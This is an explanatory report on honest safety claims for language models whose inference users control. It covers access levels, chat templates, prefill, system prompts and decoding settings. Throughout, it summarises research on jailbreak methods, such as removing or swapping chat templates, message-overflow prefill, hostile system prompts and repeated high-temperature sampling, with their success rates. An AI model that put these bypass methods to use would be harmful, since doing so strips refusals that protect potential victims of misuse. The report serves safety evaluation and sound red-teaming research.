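# What safety claims a developer can honestly make when users control inference

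## What a user can change, and what a safety claim says

A safety claim is a developer's statement that its language model behaves acceptably in some respect, for example that it refuses to help build weapons. Developers usually publish such claims in a model card, a document that comes with the model and describes its abilities and limits and the tests used to measure them. Each test is run with particular settings, and the result holds for those settings.

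Whether anyone else will use the same settings depends on who controls inference, the process of running a trained model to produce text. When people use a chatbot on a company's website, the company controls nearly all of it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run the model themselves. This is called self-hosting, and it means the model runs on machines the user controls, without the developer's filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI tested that model before release, but each person who downloads it chooses their own settings.

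### From request to answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write an e-mail impersonating a bank, a request that most developers train their models to refuse. The software around the model first puts the conversation into a list and labels each entry with a role. The list usually starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, and the user's request follows.

A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in which it reads and writes, so a list of messages must first be converted into such a sequence. The chat template does this using a fixed format of special tokens that mark which text comes from the system, the user and the model. These markers differ from model to model. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, shows two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, that use quite different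 markers. Either model would perform far worse with the wrong ones.

The template normally ends with a marker that opens the model's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering. After this marker, the user can add a prefill, which is the opening words of the answer, and the model continues from there. Prefilling is a standard option in Hugging Face's software and has ordinary uses. For example, a programmer who needs output in a fixed data format can start the answer in that format.

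Now the model computes. For each token in its vocabulary it gives a probability that this token comes next, which Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write as

P_M(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where M is the model, x the input and y_1 to y_{t−1} the answer so far. A decoding rule then picks one token. It may always take the most probable one, or it may draw at random, with settings such as temperature, top-p and top-k that govern how often unlikely tokens get through. The software adds the chosen token to the sequence and the model computes again, until it produces a token that marks the end.

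Nothing in this loop checks whether the request is harmful. The model generates a refusal like any other text, because training made its first words very probable after requests of this kind. If tokens that begin a refusal had, hypothetically, 98 percent of the probability after the bank e-mail request, the decoding rule could still select a token from the other 2 percent. A prefill supplies the opening words, so those probabilities are never used and the model continues from text it did not produce. Struppek and colleagues found that prefilling often works more than 95 percent of the time on open-weight models.

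Who can set each step depends on how the user reaches the model. An API (the second column below) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's servers.

| Step | Chat app | API | Self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Provider; users can sometimes add saved instructions | Customer | User |
| User message | User | Customer, or the customer's own users | User |
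| Chat template | Provider | Provider, sometimes with options for the customer | User, with the developer's template as the default |
| Opening words of the answer | Model | Customer, on models that accept prefill | User |
| Next-token probabilities | Developer's weights | Developer's weights | Weights the user can alter |
| Decoding settings | Provider | Customer, on models that accept them | User |
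| Filters on requests and answers | Provider | Provider | User, who can leave them out |

People who self-host a model don't necessarily change all of this. OpenAI (2025) notes in its guide to the gpt-oss template that people who run the models through an API or a provider such as Ollama need not think about formatting, because the software handles it. Only those who write their own inference code have to reproduce the template. Most self-hosters may well never touch it, which matters for estimates of everyday behaviour but much less for estimates of misuse, because someone who wants to remove the protection will make the effort.

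### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

The last row of the table describes a different kind of protection from the refusal in the example. Model-level safeguards are safety behaviours trained into the weights, mainly refusal of harmful requests. System-level safeguards operate outside the weights and include filters that read requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans. A user who downloads the weights gets only the model-level safeguards. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is very valuable, but they also say that anyone who has the model can trivially disable those filters.

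Some system-level safeguards have no downloadable version. According to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass a verification programme, keeps data from its use for 30 days, and can restrict or ban a single end customer of a business that resells access. Each of these measures needs a server between the user and the model, as does recalling a model. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, since nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies they have.

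OpenAI says it called *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build and maintain the systems around the models. The company says businesses may need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. It also concedes that determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI could then neither add mitigations nor revoke access.

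A tester has to decide whether to measure a model alone or together with the safeguards around it. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares an open-weight Chinese model with closed American ones. CAISI measured the closed models' capabilities with system-level safeguards switched off, but measured their resistance to misuse on the versions sold to the public, which include filters. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers for both tests, without such filters. The misuse comparison is therefore a fair picture of what users encounter, but would be misleading as a ranking of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

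### Five access levels

An access level is the set of things a given user can change. Five are enough to sort most of the evidence, and each adds controls to the one before:

1. The user message only. This is someone typing into a chat app.
2. The system prompt as well, as on a restrictive API.
3. Decoding settings and prefill as well, as on a permissive API.
4. The template and the raw tokens as well, with no outside filter. Anyone who self-hosts unaltered weights is here.
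5. The weights themselves, through further training or direct editing, which can take the refusals out.

Real services do not fit this order perfectly. A chat app that lets users save standing instructions, as Anthropic's does, lies between levels 1 and 2. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its API, lets customers set the system prompt, the messages and the tools, but a request with a prefill returns an error on models that do not support it. Newer models are stricter, so code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October 2026, because temperature, top-p, top-k and prefill can each return an error. That leaves customers of the newer model close to level 2. According to a table that a user compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before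 they answer, also mostly accept no sampling settings.

Companies that host open-weight models tend to let users change more. NVIDIA's *deepseek-v4-pro-0813*, a page for a hosted DeepSeek model, has sample code in which the caller sets temperature, top-p and a template option that turns off the model's reasoning. Huawei Cloud offers prefill on the older DeepSeek-V3.2. The same weights can therefore be at level 1 in one product, level 3 in another and level 5 on a user's own machine. Fine-tuning services, which let customers train a provider's model further, don't fit this order of levels, because their customers change the weights without changing the template.

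Published classifications of attackers also disagree, using the same terms for different levels of access. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three attackers on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The end user controls only the prompt. The black-box attacker controls the entire input, including the template, but not the decoding. The white-box attacker runs the model locally and also controls decoding, but does not change the weights. In *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, "black-box" covers only what passes through the public interface, control of decoding counts as "gray-box", and "white-box" means access to the parameters and gradients. A claim that a model resists black-box attacks would therefore cover template changes under the first scheme but not the second, so it is safer for a developer to list the controls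 the attacker has.

### The parts of a safety claim

The access level is one of six things a reader needs in order to use a safety claim. The others are the property, the configuration, the attacker's effort, the measure and the result. CAISI published enough about its test of GLM-5.2 on malicious hacking requests to fill in all six. (A jailbreak, in the fourth row, is a wording that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse.)

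| Part | What it states | CAISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The behaviour in question | Refusal of hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose |
| Configuration | Weights, template, system prompt, decoding settings, filters | 8-bit version of the weights on CAISI's servers, with the developer's recommended system prompt and decoding settings |
| Access level | What the attacker could change | The user message |
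| Attacker effort | Methods, number of tries | One turn; the best of 30 public jailbreaks |
| Measure | How the tester counted | Share of answers to 30 requests that model graders scored as fully compliant |
| Result | The number | Low, with and without a jailbreak |

A small change in the property claimed can change whether the claim is true. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of these malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that had it develop working software exploits step by step, with no malicious purpose stated. For this model, "refuses malicious hacking requests" is therefore largely true, but "does not help write exploits" is false. Claims about final answers also don't cover a model's reasoning text, all of which a self-hoster sees. OpenAI warns that it did not train the gpt-oss models to the same safety standards in their reasoning as in their final answers,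 and advises businesses to keep the reasoning from users.

The configuration affects test results even when nobody is attacking the model. GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. *Chat templates*, part of the manual for the widely used testing program lm-evaluation-harness, describes the template, the system prompt and a prefix for the answer as options the tester can set. Two testers can therefore report different scores for the same weights without either making a mistake. CAISI cautions that tests run through Z.ai's API might give different results from its own, especially on security and safeguards.

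Access and effort make up most of a threat model, which states who might attack, what they can change, how much effort they spend and what they want. A good threat model also states what the test left out. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assumes an attacker who submits a single prompt to a hosted service and sees the reply. It excludes multi-turn conversations and anything that needs privileged access, and assumes the attacker has no access to weights or system prompts. A good score on this benchmark supports a level 1 claim about a whole product, against an attacker who tries once.

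Limiting a user to one try per request matters because a harmful answer that is rare in one try can become likely over many. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a request that draws a harmful answer one time in a hundred will draw at least one in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. A tester who counts single tries would therefore describe the model as almost perfectly safe, while a tester who counts any success in 392 tries would describe the same model as almost perfectly unsafe. Both would call their figure an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a stated attack and a stated way of counting.

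The judge that grades the answers also introduces error. If the true rate of harmful answers is α, and the judge catches a share TPR of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the rate it reports will on average be TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce harmful answers half the time, with a judge that classifies 80 percent of the answers from each correctly. The reported rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge misses more harmful answers from one system and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the other. An attack success rate (ASR) is therefore an estimate of how a system behaves, and its error depends on quantities that model cards seldom report, such as the judge's TPR and FPR.

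### The worst case at each level

The access level differs from the other five parts in one respect: there is a rule for carrying results from one level to another. Let c stand for everything a user sets, from the wording of the request up to the weights, and let an access level A be the set of all c that a user at that level can bring about. Keep the list of harmful goals, the definition of harm and the number of tries the same throughout. P(harm | c) is then the probability of a harmful answer in configuration c, and the risk at level A is the worst such rate that the level allows:

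R(A) = max over c in A of P(harm | c)

Suppose A is contained in B, so a user at level B can do everything a user at level A can do, and more. The worst configuration in A is then also available in B, so the maximum over B is at least as large as the maximum over A, and R(A) ≤ R(B).

Under this inequality, a failure rate found at a low level is a lower bound for every level above it. If some wording in a chat app gets harmful answers 30 percent of the time, then someone who self-hosts the same weights can get at least 30 percent by reproducing the app's setup. But a pass at a low level doesn't limit the failure rate at higher levels. A model with a worst case of 3 percent at level 1 might have a worst case of 3 percent or 90 percent at level 3, and more testing at level 1 can't show which. This is why CAISI describes its prompt-only results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound.

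A reassuring result at one level also applies to lower levels, but not necessarily to higher ones. If R(B) is small, R(A) is small too, so a developer who wants one test to cover every kind of user should run it at the highest level that any of them will have. But nobody observes R(B) itself. A tester tries some of the configurations in B and reports the worst result, and the true maximum may be among those not tried. So even at the level tested, how much a pass shows depends on how thoroughly the tester searched. A failure is evidence of risk however limited the search, subject only to the usual sampling and grading error.

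The formula can also slightly understate the risk, because it uses the single worst configuration across all the goals. A real attacker can pick a different configuration for each goal and do at least as well. The inequality also holds for that attacker.

A self-hoster cannot copy a company's private filter, so the hosted product's configurations are not a subset of the self-hoster's. The inequality still holds if the filter only withholds answers, because removing it then cannot lower the harm rate. It can fail if the hosted product has tools, such as web search, that the self-hoster lacks. It fails across different models, so test results for a company's hosted flagship can't be applied to the smaller model whose weights it gives away. The rule also gives no ranking when two services overlap but neither contains the other, for example when one accepts prefill but no temperature setting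 and the other does the reverse.

### What "honest" means here

In the rest of this report, a safety claim is honest if it does not lead readers who rely on it to expect protection that nobody tested or that the user can switch off. A true claim can fail this standard. For example, "The model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests" may accurately report a test at level 1 with filters running. But if the developer printed it without conditions on the download page for the weights, many readers would expect the same refusal rate at level 4, where nobody tested the model and the filters are gone.

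A developer can honestly release a model that fails at level 5, as long as it doesn't claim the model is safe at that level. The claim can be simply worded. For example, Anthropic puts a watermark, a hidden statistical mark, into text from some of its models. According to the release notes for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, text might lack the mark if the request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. That sentence names the property, the model and the user's action that can undo it.

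How much a claim must state also depends on who will rely on it. Suppose a hospital runs gpt-oss-120b behind its own website, with the template and settings OpenAI recommends, and patients can only type messages. Those patients are at level 1, so the right evidence for the hospital is a level 1 result for the bare model in that configuration. An official who wants to know what a malicious group could do after downloading the same model needs level 5 results, and would learn almost nothing from the level 1 result.

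## Chat templates and system prompts

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with suitable answers, nearly all of them formatted in the model's own chat template. The model could learn to refuse harmful requests in general, or only those formatted with that template's arrangement of special tokens. Both would fit the training examples equally well, and a test that uses the default template can't distinguish them. The difference appears only when someone changes the template, which anyone at level 4 can do.

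### ChatBug

Jiang, Xu and colleagues gave the first systematic account of this weakness in *ChatBug* (2025, first circulated in 2024). They note that developers train models to follow the template, but users don't have to follow it. They tested two classes of attack. In a format mismatch attack, the user changes or leaves out the template's special tokens. In a message overflow attack, which is a kind of prefill, the user's text runs into the space reserved for the model's answer, so the model continues an answer it did not begin.

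The researchers sent 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used test set, to eight models. Four were open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3), and four were hosted (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus). A classifier judged which answers were harmful. Llama-3 gave no harmful answers with its template in place. Without the template, 50.0 percent of its answers were harmful, and the most effective overflow attack raised that rate to 94.1 percent.

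Hosting a model did not always protect it. GPT-3.5's API let the researchers change the format, and removing the template raised the attack success rate from 6.3 to 76.9 percent. The Gemini and Claude APIs did not allow this, so only the overflow attacks were possible. The highest success rates for those attacks were 91.0 percent on Gemini Pro, 83.1 percent on Claude 2.1 and 48.1 percent on Claude 3 Opus.

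A tester who counts missing refusals in these tests would overstate the harm. Without its template, Vicuna produced no refusal phrase in 90.6 percent of its answers, but the classifier judged only 40.4 percent harmful. Some of the others may have been rambling or off-topic, since a chat model also does ordinary tasks less well without its template.

On Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3, replacing the template with another model's led to far fewer harmful answers than removing it. Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 1.5 percent of requests in Vicuna's format and 0.2 percent in one of OpenAI's. Its refusals evidently don't depend on the exact tokens of its own template, and a recognisable chat format seems to be enough. For Vicuna and GPT-3.5, however, using another model's template was about as bad as using none. Vicuna gave 37.9 percent harmful answers in the OpenAI format and 40.4 percent with no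 template, while GPT-3.5 gave 77.7 percent in Vicuna's format and 76.9 percent with no template.

Format changes also made ordinary jailbreaks stronger. GPTFuzzer, an automated method for writing jailbreaks, got harmful answers from Llama-2 for 7.3 percent of requests with the template and 83.3 percent without it. So even a test with a serious jailbreak can look reassuring if the tester never changes the template.

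Jiang and colleagues then tried to repair Vicuna through adversarial training, training the model on examples of the attacks until it refused them. After 20 passes through the data, the format mismatch attacks no longer worked, and the overflow attacks succeeded 1.9 and 6.4 percent of the time. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and instruction-following, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. The researchers compare this to dropping from the level of Llama-2's 70-billion-parameter chat model to below that of its 7-billion one. After five passes, the score fell only to 6.15, but attacks in the OpenAI format still succeeded 33.3 percent of the time. The researchers tested the retrained model only against the kinds of attack used in the training, so the results do not show that Vicuna would refuse in an unanticipated format.

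### Later tests without the template

Three studies make similar comparisons on other models, though each had a different main subject. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma et al., 2026) compared each model's own template with a minimal one on 700 harmful prompts. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal et al., 2026) used HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) used its own set of 210 questions. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

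| Study | Model | Own template | None or minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 3.7 | 40.4 |
| | Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 55.6 |
| | Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 12.7 |
| | Llama-3 8B | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 76.9 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | 1.7 | 18.6 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 9.3 | 29.6 |
| | Gemma-2 9B | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B | 12.2 | 35.4 |
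| | Gemma-2 2B | 11.6 | 17.8 |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7 | 33.9 |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | 16.7 | 32.9 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 42.4 | 24.3 |

Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between studies, which used different requests and judges. Kim and colleagues counted any answer that their judge scored above zero for harm. For one set of Llama-3.1 answers, the rate was 32.9 percent with that judge, 24.8 percent with human raters and 5.7 percent with OpenAI's moderation tool.

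The rate rises in twelve of the thirteen comparisons. The exception is Qwen3 4B, the newest model in the table, which gave fewer harmful answers without its template. A developer therefore can't assume that the default configuration is the safest. None of these models came out in 2026, and apart from GPT-3.5 none has more than 9 billion parameters, so the table is weak evidence about the large models that people download now. Developers may since have trained models to refuse in several formats, or the weakness may remain.

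Testing a model with one altered template doesn't show how it will behave with another. When Guo and colleagues also tried a template written by an adversary, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 0.9 percent of requests and Qwen2.5 to 11.6 percent. Gemma-2, which had held up best with the minimal template, gave them to 49.9 percent. Removing part of a template can also be worse than removing all of it. For Qwen2.5 3B, Budathoki and colleagues measured a harmful answer rate of 48.8 percent without one group of markers and 32.1 percent with the bare request. A developer who wants to find the worst case at level 4 has to search through formats.

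Chat templates affect more than refusals. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight open-weight models about themselves with and without the template. Removing it lowered the share of answers containing a disclaimer such as being "just an AI" from 53 to 36 percent, and raised the share describing feelings or experiences from 1 to 15 percent. All eight models moved in the same direction. A claim that a model doesn't profess feelings therefore depends on the template as much as a claim about refusals does. Even harmless creative work changes. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models asked for a metaphor about time mostly chose a river or a weaver with their templates, and varied much more without them.

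Format, in the looser sense of style, also matters at level 1, where the user can only choose words. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, which covers 36 models and seven benchmarks, nearly all the models gave more harmful answers when a request contained stylistic patterns unrelated to its purpose. In those cases, the patterns overlapped more with the text used to train the model to follow instructions.

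### Evidence from inside the models

A model's internal state at each token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The states at template markers before the request therefore hold no information about it, but those at markers between the request and the answer can. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied these later markers in six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

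They first looked at attention, which sets how much each earlier token contributes to the current state. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and measured where attention went just before the answer began. With harmful requests, attention shifted from the words of the request to the template markers. In one part of Llama-3 8B, for example, it shifted from "tea" to the marker that names the assistant.

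Attention shows where information could come from, but not whether the decision depends on it. So the researchers ran each model on a harmful request and replaced some of its internal values with values from a harmless one. A simple classifier, trained on the model's final internal state, estimated whether the model was about to comply. Replacing values at the template markers in only a few attention components pushed the model strongly towards compliance. Replacing values at the words of the request had much less effect in most models.

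The researchers then made the same replacement at the template markers while the models wrote full answers to HarmBench requests. The models complied about as often as they did under three published jailbreak methods, and sometimes more often, although the requests had not changed. Information about whether a request is harmful seems to collect at the template markers, and the first words of the answer seem to depend heavily on it.

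*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a strong signal of harmfulness in the model's internal states at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. When the researchers inserted those tokens again partway through a harmful answer, the signal was clearer at later points in the answer.

A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open-weight models by placing the same text just before or just after the markers that open the model's turn. The text did far more damage to safety when it came after the markers. The paper warns about text-completion interfaces, where an API customer sends one raw string instead of a list of messages and so decides where the markers go.

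None of this proves that removing the template works by removing the place where the signal collects, because Leong and colleagues kept the markers and changed only the values there. Maczan did test removal, comparing chat models with the base models they came from, which have learned to continue text but not to act as assistants. On a line from a base model's average internal state (0) to that of its chat version with the template (1), the chat version without the template lay at 0.38 on average. Removing the template thus moved the models more than halfway back towards their state before chat training. But his prompts were about the models themselves, and the line captures every difference between the two versions, so he treats the result only as supporting evidence.

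Leong and colleagues also tested a defence that checks the model's internal state as it writes and, if the state looks harmful, adjusts it towards refusal. The defence cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak method from 94.3 to 11.9 percent on Gemma-2 9B and from 56.6 to 16.2 percent on Llama-3 8B. But it runs in the inference code, so a self-hoster can leave it out. A developer who used it could include it in a claim about a hosted product but not about the weights.

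### Further training in one format

Developers and users often train a released model further, and the template they use for this can decide where its refusals survive. Budathoki and colleagues studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher". They used three pairs of chat models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and a set of harmless instructions. The student minimised

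L = (1 − α) L_CE + α L_KD, with α = 0.5

where L_CE measures how far the student is from the reference answers and L_KD how far it is from the teacher's probabilities. One version of each student trained on text in its chat template and the other on the same text without the special tokens. The main tests all used the chat template.

Training on the harmless data still weakened refusals, usually more when the data was in the chat template. On HarmBench, the Llama student's rate of harmful answers rose from 12.2 percent to 39.8 percent after training in the template and 29.8 percent after training in plain text. The researchers suggest distilling in plain text and deploying with the template. This sacrifices some usefulness. The Gemma student's score for matching reference answers rose from 22.4 to only 23.6, compared with 30.2 when it was trained with the template.

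When the researchers repeated their safety tests without the template, the results showed a larger problem with this advice. The table gives the percentages of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests.

| Student | Distillation format | Tested with template | Tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | Before distillation | 26.7 | 35.2 |
| | Chat template | 30.9 | 54.4 |
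| | Plain text | 27.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Before distillation | 16.0 | 19.9 |
| | Chat template | 51.4 | 71.5 |
| | Plain text | 19.2 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Before distillation | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| | Chat template | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| | Plain text | 34.9 | 57.7 |

The students distilled in plain text look almost unchanged with the template, but without it their rates are 13 to 21 points higher than before distillation. The recipe may still suit a company that controls the template. But if the company publishes the weights, the claim that "distillation preserved the model's refusals" would be true only when the template is used.

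The cause is also less clear than the study suggests. The damage was largest when student and teacher used the same format, although the study names the student's template as the main cause. For Llama on HarmBench, the two matching pairings gave rates of 29.8 and 39.8 percent, while the two mixed pairings gave 11.4 and 13.4 percent, close to the rate before distillation. Perhaps a student learns less from a teacher that uses a different format.

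Repairs can depend on format in the same way. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on harmful examples and then applied five methods for restoring its refusals. The repaired models gave harmful answers to 2.4 to 30.9 percent of requests in the format used for the repair, and to 19.7 to 42.3 percent in a minimal format. The researchers correctly conclude that acceptance tests with a single template overstate safety. However, Llama-2 already had a rate of 18.6 percent in the minimal format before the harmful fine-tuning, so their best repair had restored the model to roughly its original condition, including its weakness in that format.

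### Safety that the system prompt adds

A system prompt can make a model refuse more requests without any change to the weights. The added refusals last only while the prompt stays in place, and anyone who runs the model themselves can delete it. Third parties who redistribute the model can also tamper with the chat template that contains the prompt.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on Vicuna of a system prompt that reminded the model to be responsible. Counting harmful answers with their classifier, they found:

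| Kind of request | No safety prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| Template removed | 40.4 | 16.3 |
| OpenAI's template format | 37.9 | 2.7 |
| Message overflow, general | 89.4 | 63.3 |
| Message overflow, tailored to the request | 88.5 | 86.2 |

The safety prompt didn't reduce harm from plain requests, which Vicuna mostly refused anyway. It helped a great deal against attacks that used the wrong chat format, but hardly at all against tailored overflow attacks. It also lowered the MT-Bench score to 6.07, nearly as much as adversarial training did. A safety prompt's value depends on the attack, and a single figure for "refusals with our system prompt" doesn't show that variation.

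System prompts can also distort comparisons between models. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), the researchers gave Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 a system prompt that told them to avoid harmful content, but gave Gemma-2 none because its template has no place for one. The Gemma results therefore reflect the weights alone, while the others reflect both the weights and a safety prompt. The researchers disclosed this, but a reader who saw only the scores could mistake them for a ranking of how well each company trained its model.

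A hostile system prompt is a harder test of a model's safety than an empty one, because developers train models to give system instructions special weight. Red-teamers have attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the system message. The result of such an attack depends heavily on whether the attacker's text replaces the developer's safety prompt or follows it, and xAI's tests of Grok 4 Fast cover only the second case.

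### Grok 4 Fast

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a model with several layers of protection. xAI trained it to refuse harmful requests. In the API, xAI also puts a fixed safety prompt before every conversation, and a customer's own system message comes after it. This prompt tells the model not to answer requests that show a clear intent to commit serious crimes, and warns it about jailbreaks. Separate input filters reject some classes of request, including those about biological and chemical weapons.

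xAI reports that, with these protections, the model's answer rate on harmful requests was 0.00, rounded to two decimals. The rate stayed at 0.00 when the user's message contained a jailbreak. When the system message contained one, the rate was 0.00 or 0.01, depending on whether the model reasoned before answering. On AgentHarm, which tests harmful tasks that involve using tools, the rates were higher, at 0.08 with reasoning and 0.10 without.

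These results support a strong claim about xAI's API, but the near-zero rates would not apply if someone ran the same weights without the safety prompt and input filters. xAI reports that including its policy in the prompt "greatly reduces" harmful answers, and that the jailbreak warning greatly reduces successful attacks. The model must therefore have done noticeably worse without them, but xAI gives no refusal rate without the safety prompt, so outsiders can't tell by how much. xAI also doesn't state whether the input filters were running during the tests.

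xAI words its overall conclusion more carefully. It believes that "with these mitigations" the model presents a low risk of malicious use and loss of control. That condition is honest as long as readers understand that the mitigations include text and filters that only xAI can keep in place.

The same card does report honesty results under two prompts. On MASK, a test that pressures models to state things they don't believe, Grok 4 Fast was dishonest 47 percent of the time with reasoning and 63 percent without it. When xAI added an instruction to answer truthfully, the rates fell to 21 and 54 percent. xAI discloses that its deployed prompt did not include this instruction and recommends that developers who need truthful answers add it and keep reasoning on. These figures show customers how much the instruction helps. Similar figures for refusals would have shown how much of Grok's safety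 came from its weights rather than its prompt.

### Claims these results allow

A developer could truthfully make each claim in the second column. The third column gives a change that would take a user outside it.

| Evidence | Claim it allows | Change outside the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B on AdvBench | "Gave no harmful answers to 520 plain requests in its own template" | Removing the template (50.0 percent harmful) |
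| Vicuna after 20 passes of adversarial training | "Refuses nearly all AdvBench requests under the attack types used in training" | A kind of format change absent from the training |
| Gemma-2 2B distilled in plain text | "Distillation raised harmful answers on SORRY-Bench by 3 points in the chat template" | Removing the template (a rise of 21 points) |
| Grok 4 Fast | "Refuses almost all harmful requests in our tests when used with our safety prompt" | Any use without that prompt (no figure published) |

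The evidence from inside the models gives developers reason to doubt that a good result in one template will hold in others, and so to run the extra tests before they claim more. It doesn't establish the refusal rate under any template.

To claim that a model's refusals are in its weights, whatever the prompt, a developer would have to test it with the default template, no template, other models' templates and formats written by an adversary, each with both an empty and a hostile system prompt. The developer should publish the highest rate of compliance with harmful requests found in any of these tests.

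## Decoding settings and repeated sampling

Decoding settings change how the software picks each token from the probabilities the model computes. They don't change the weights or, unlike a chat template, the input. Anyone at level 3 or above can change these settings, and any user, even in a chat app, can ask the same question again. The two matter most in combination. A setting that makes rare harmful answers slightly more common hardly affects someone who asks once, but it can determine whether someone who asks fifty times gets one.

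### Temperature, top-k and top-p

For each token i in its vocabulary, the model computes a score z_i, called a logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature. At T = 1 the result is the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature gives likely tokens a larger share, and a higher one shifts probability towards unlikely tokens. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

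Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and draws a token at random according to them.

Suppose only two first tokens are possible after a harmful request. One begins a refusal and the other begins to comply, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 4. At temperature T, the chance of compliance is p = 1 / (1 + exp(4 / T)). If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one compliant answer in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

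| Temperature | Compliance in one try | At least once in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.13% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 1.8% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 6.5% | 97% |

Every row uses the same weights, but a tester who asked once at temperature 0.6 would almost certainly see a refusal, while a user who asked 50 times at temperature 1.5 would almost certainly get an answer.

Whether repeated sampling can produce compliance also depends on top-p. At temperature 1.0 the refusal token has 98.2 percent of the probability, so a top-p of 0.95 keeps only that token, and no number of tries will produce compliance. At temperature 1.5 the refusal token has only 93.5 percent, so the same top-p keeps both tokens if the software applies temperature first. Top-k has no probability threshold, so any k of 2 or more keeps both tokens, however unlikely the second one is.

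The example assumes that the first token determines the whole answer, which is only roughly true. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that only 31 of 8,512 refusals that seven models wrote with greedy decoding opened as if complying. But an unusual opening often still leads to a refusal. When the researchers raised the temperature to 2.0 for Qwen2.5 7B, 43 percent of its answers to requests it normally refused departed from its usual opening within four tokens, but most of these still refused in other words.

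### Riskier settings or more tries?

Interest in decoding as a weakness goes back to 2023, when Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested open-weight models under 49 decoding settings. They drew eight answers per setting, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful one. This worked for 89 percent of requests on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31 percent for an established attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the established attack got only one answer per request, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

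A rerun of the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 used 100 requests and drew 49 answers to each request at each of the 49 settings. The average share of harmful answers stayed near 20 percent across settings, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose with temperature, top-k and top-p.

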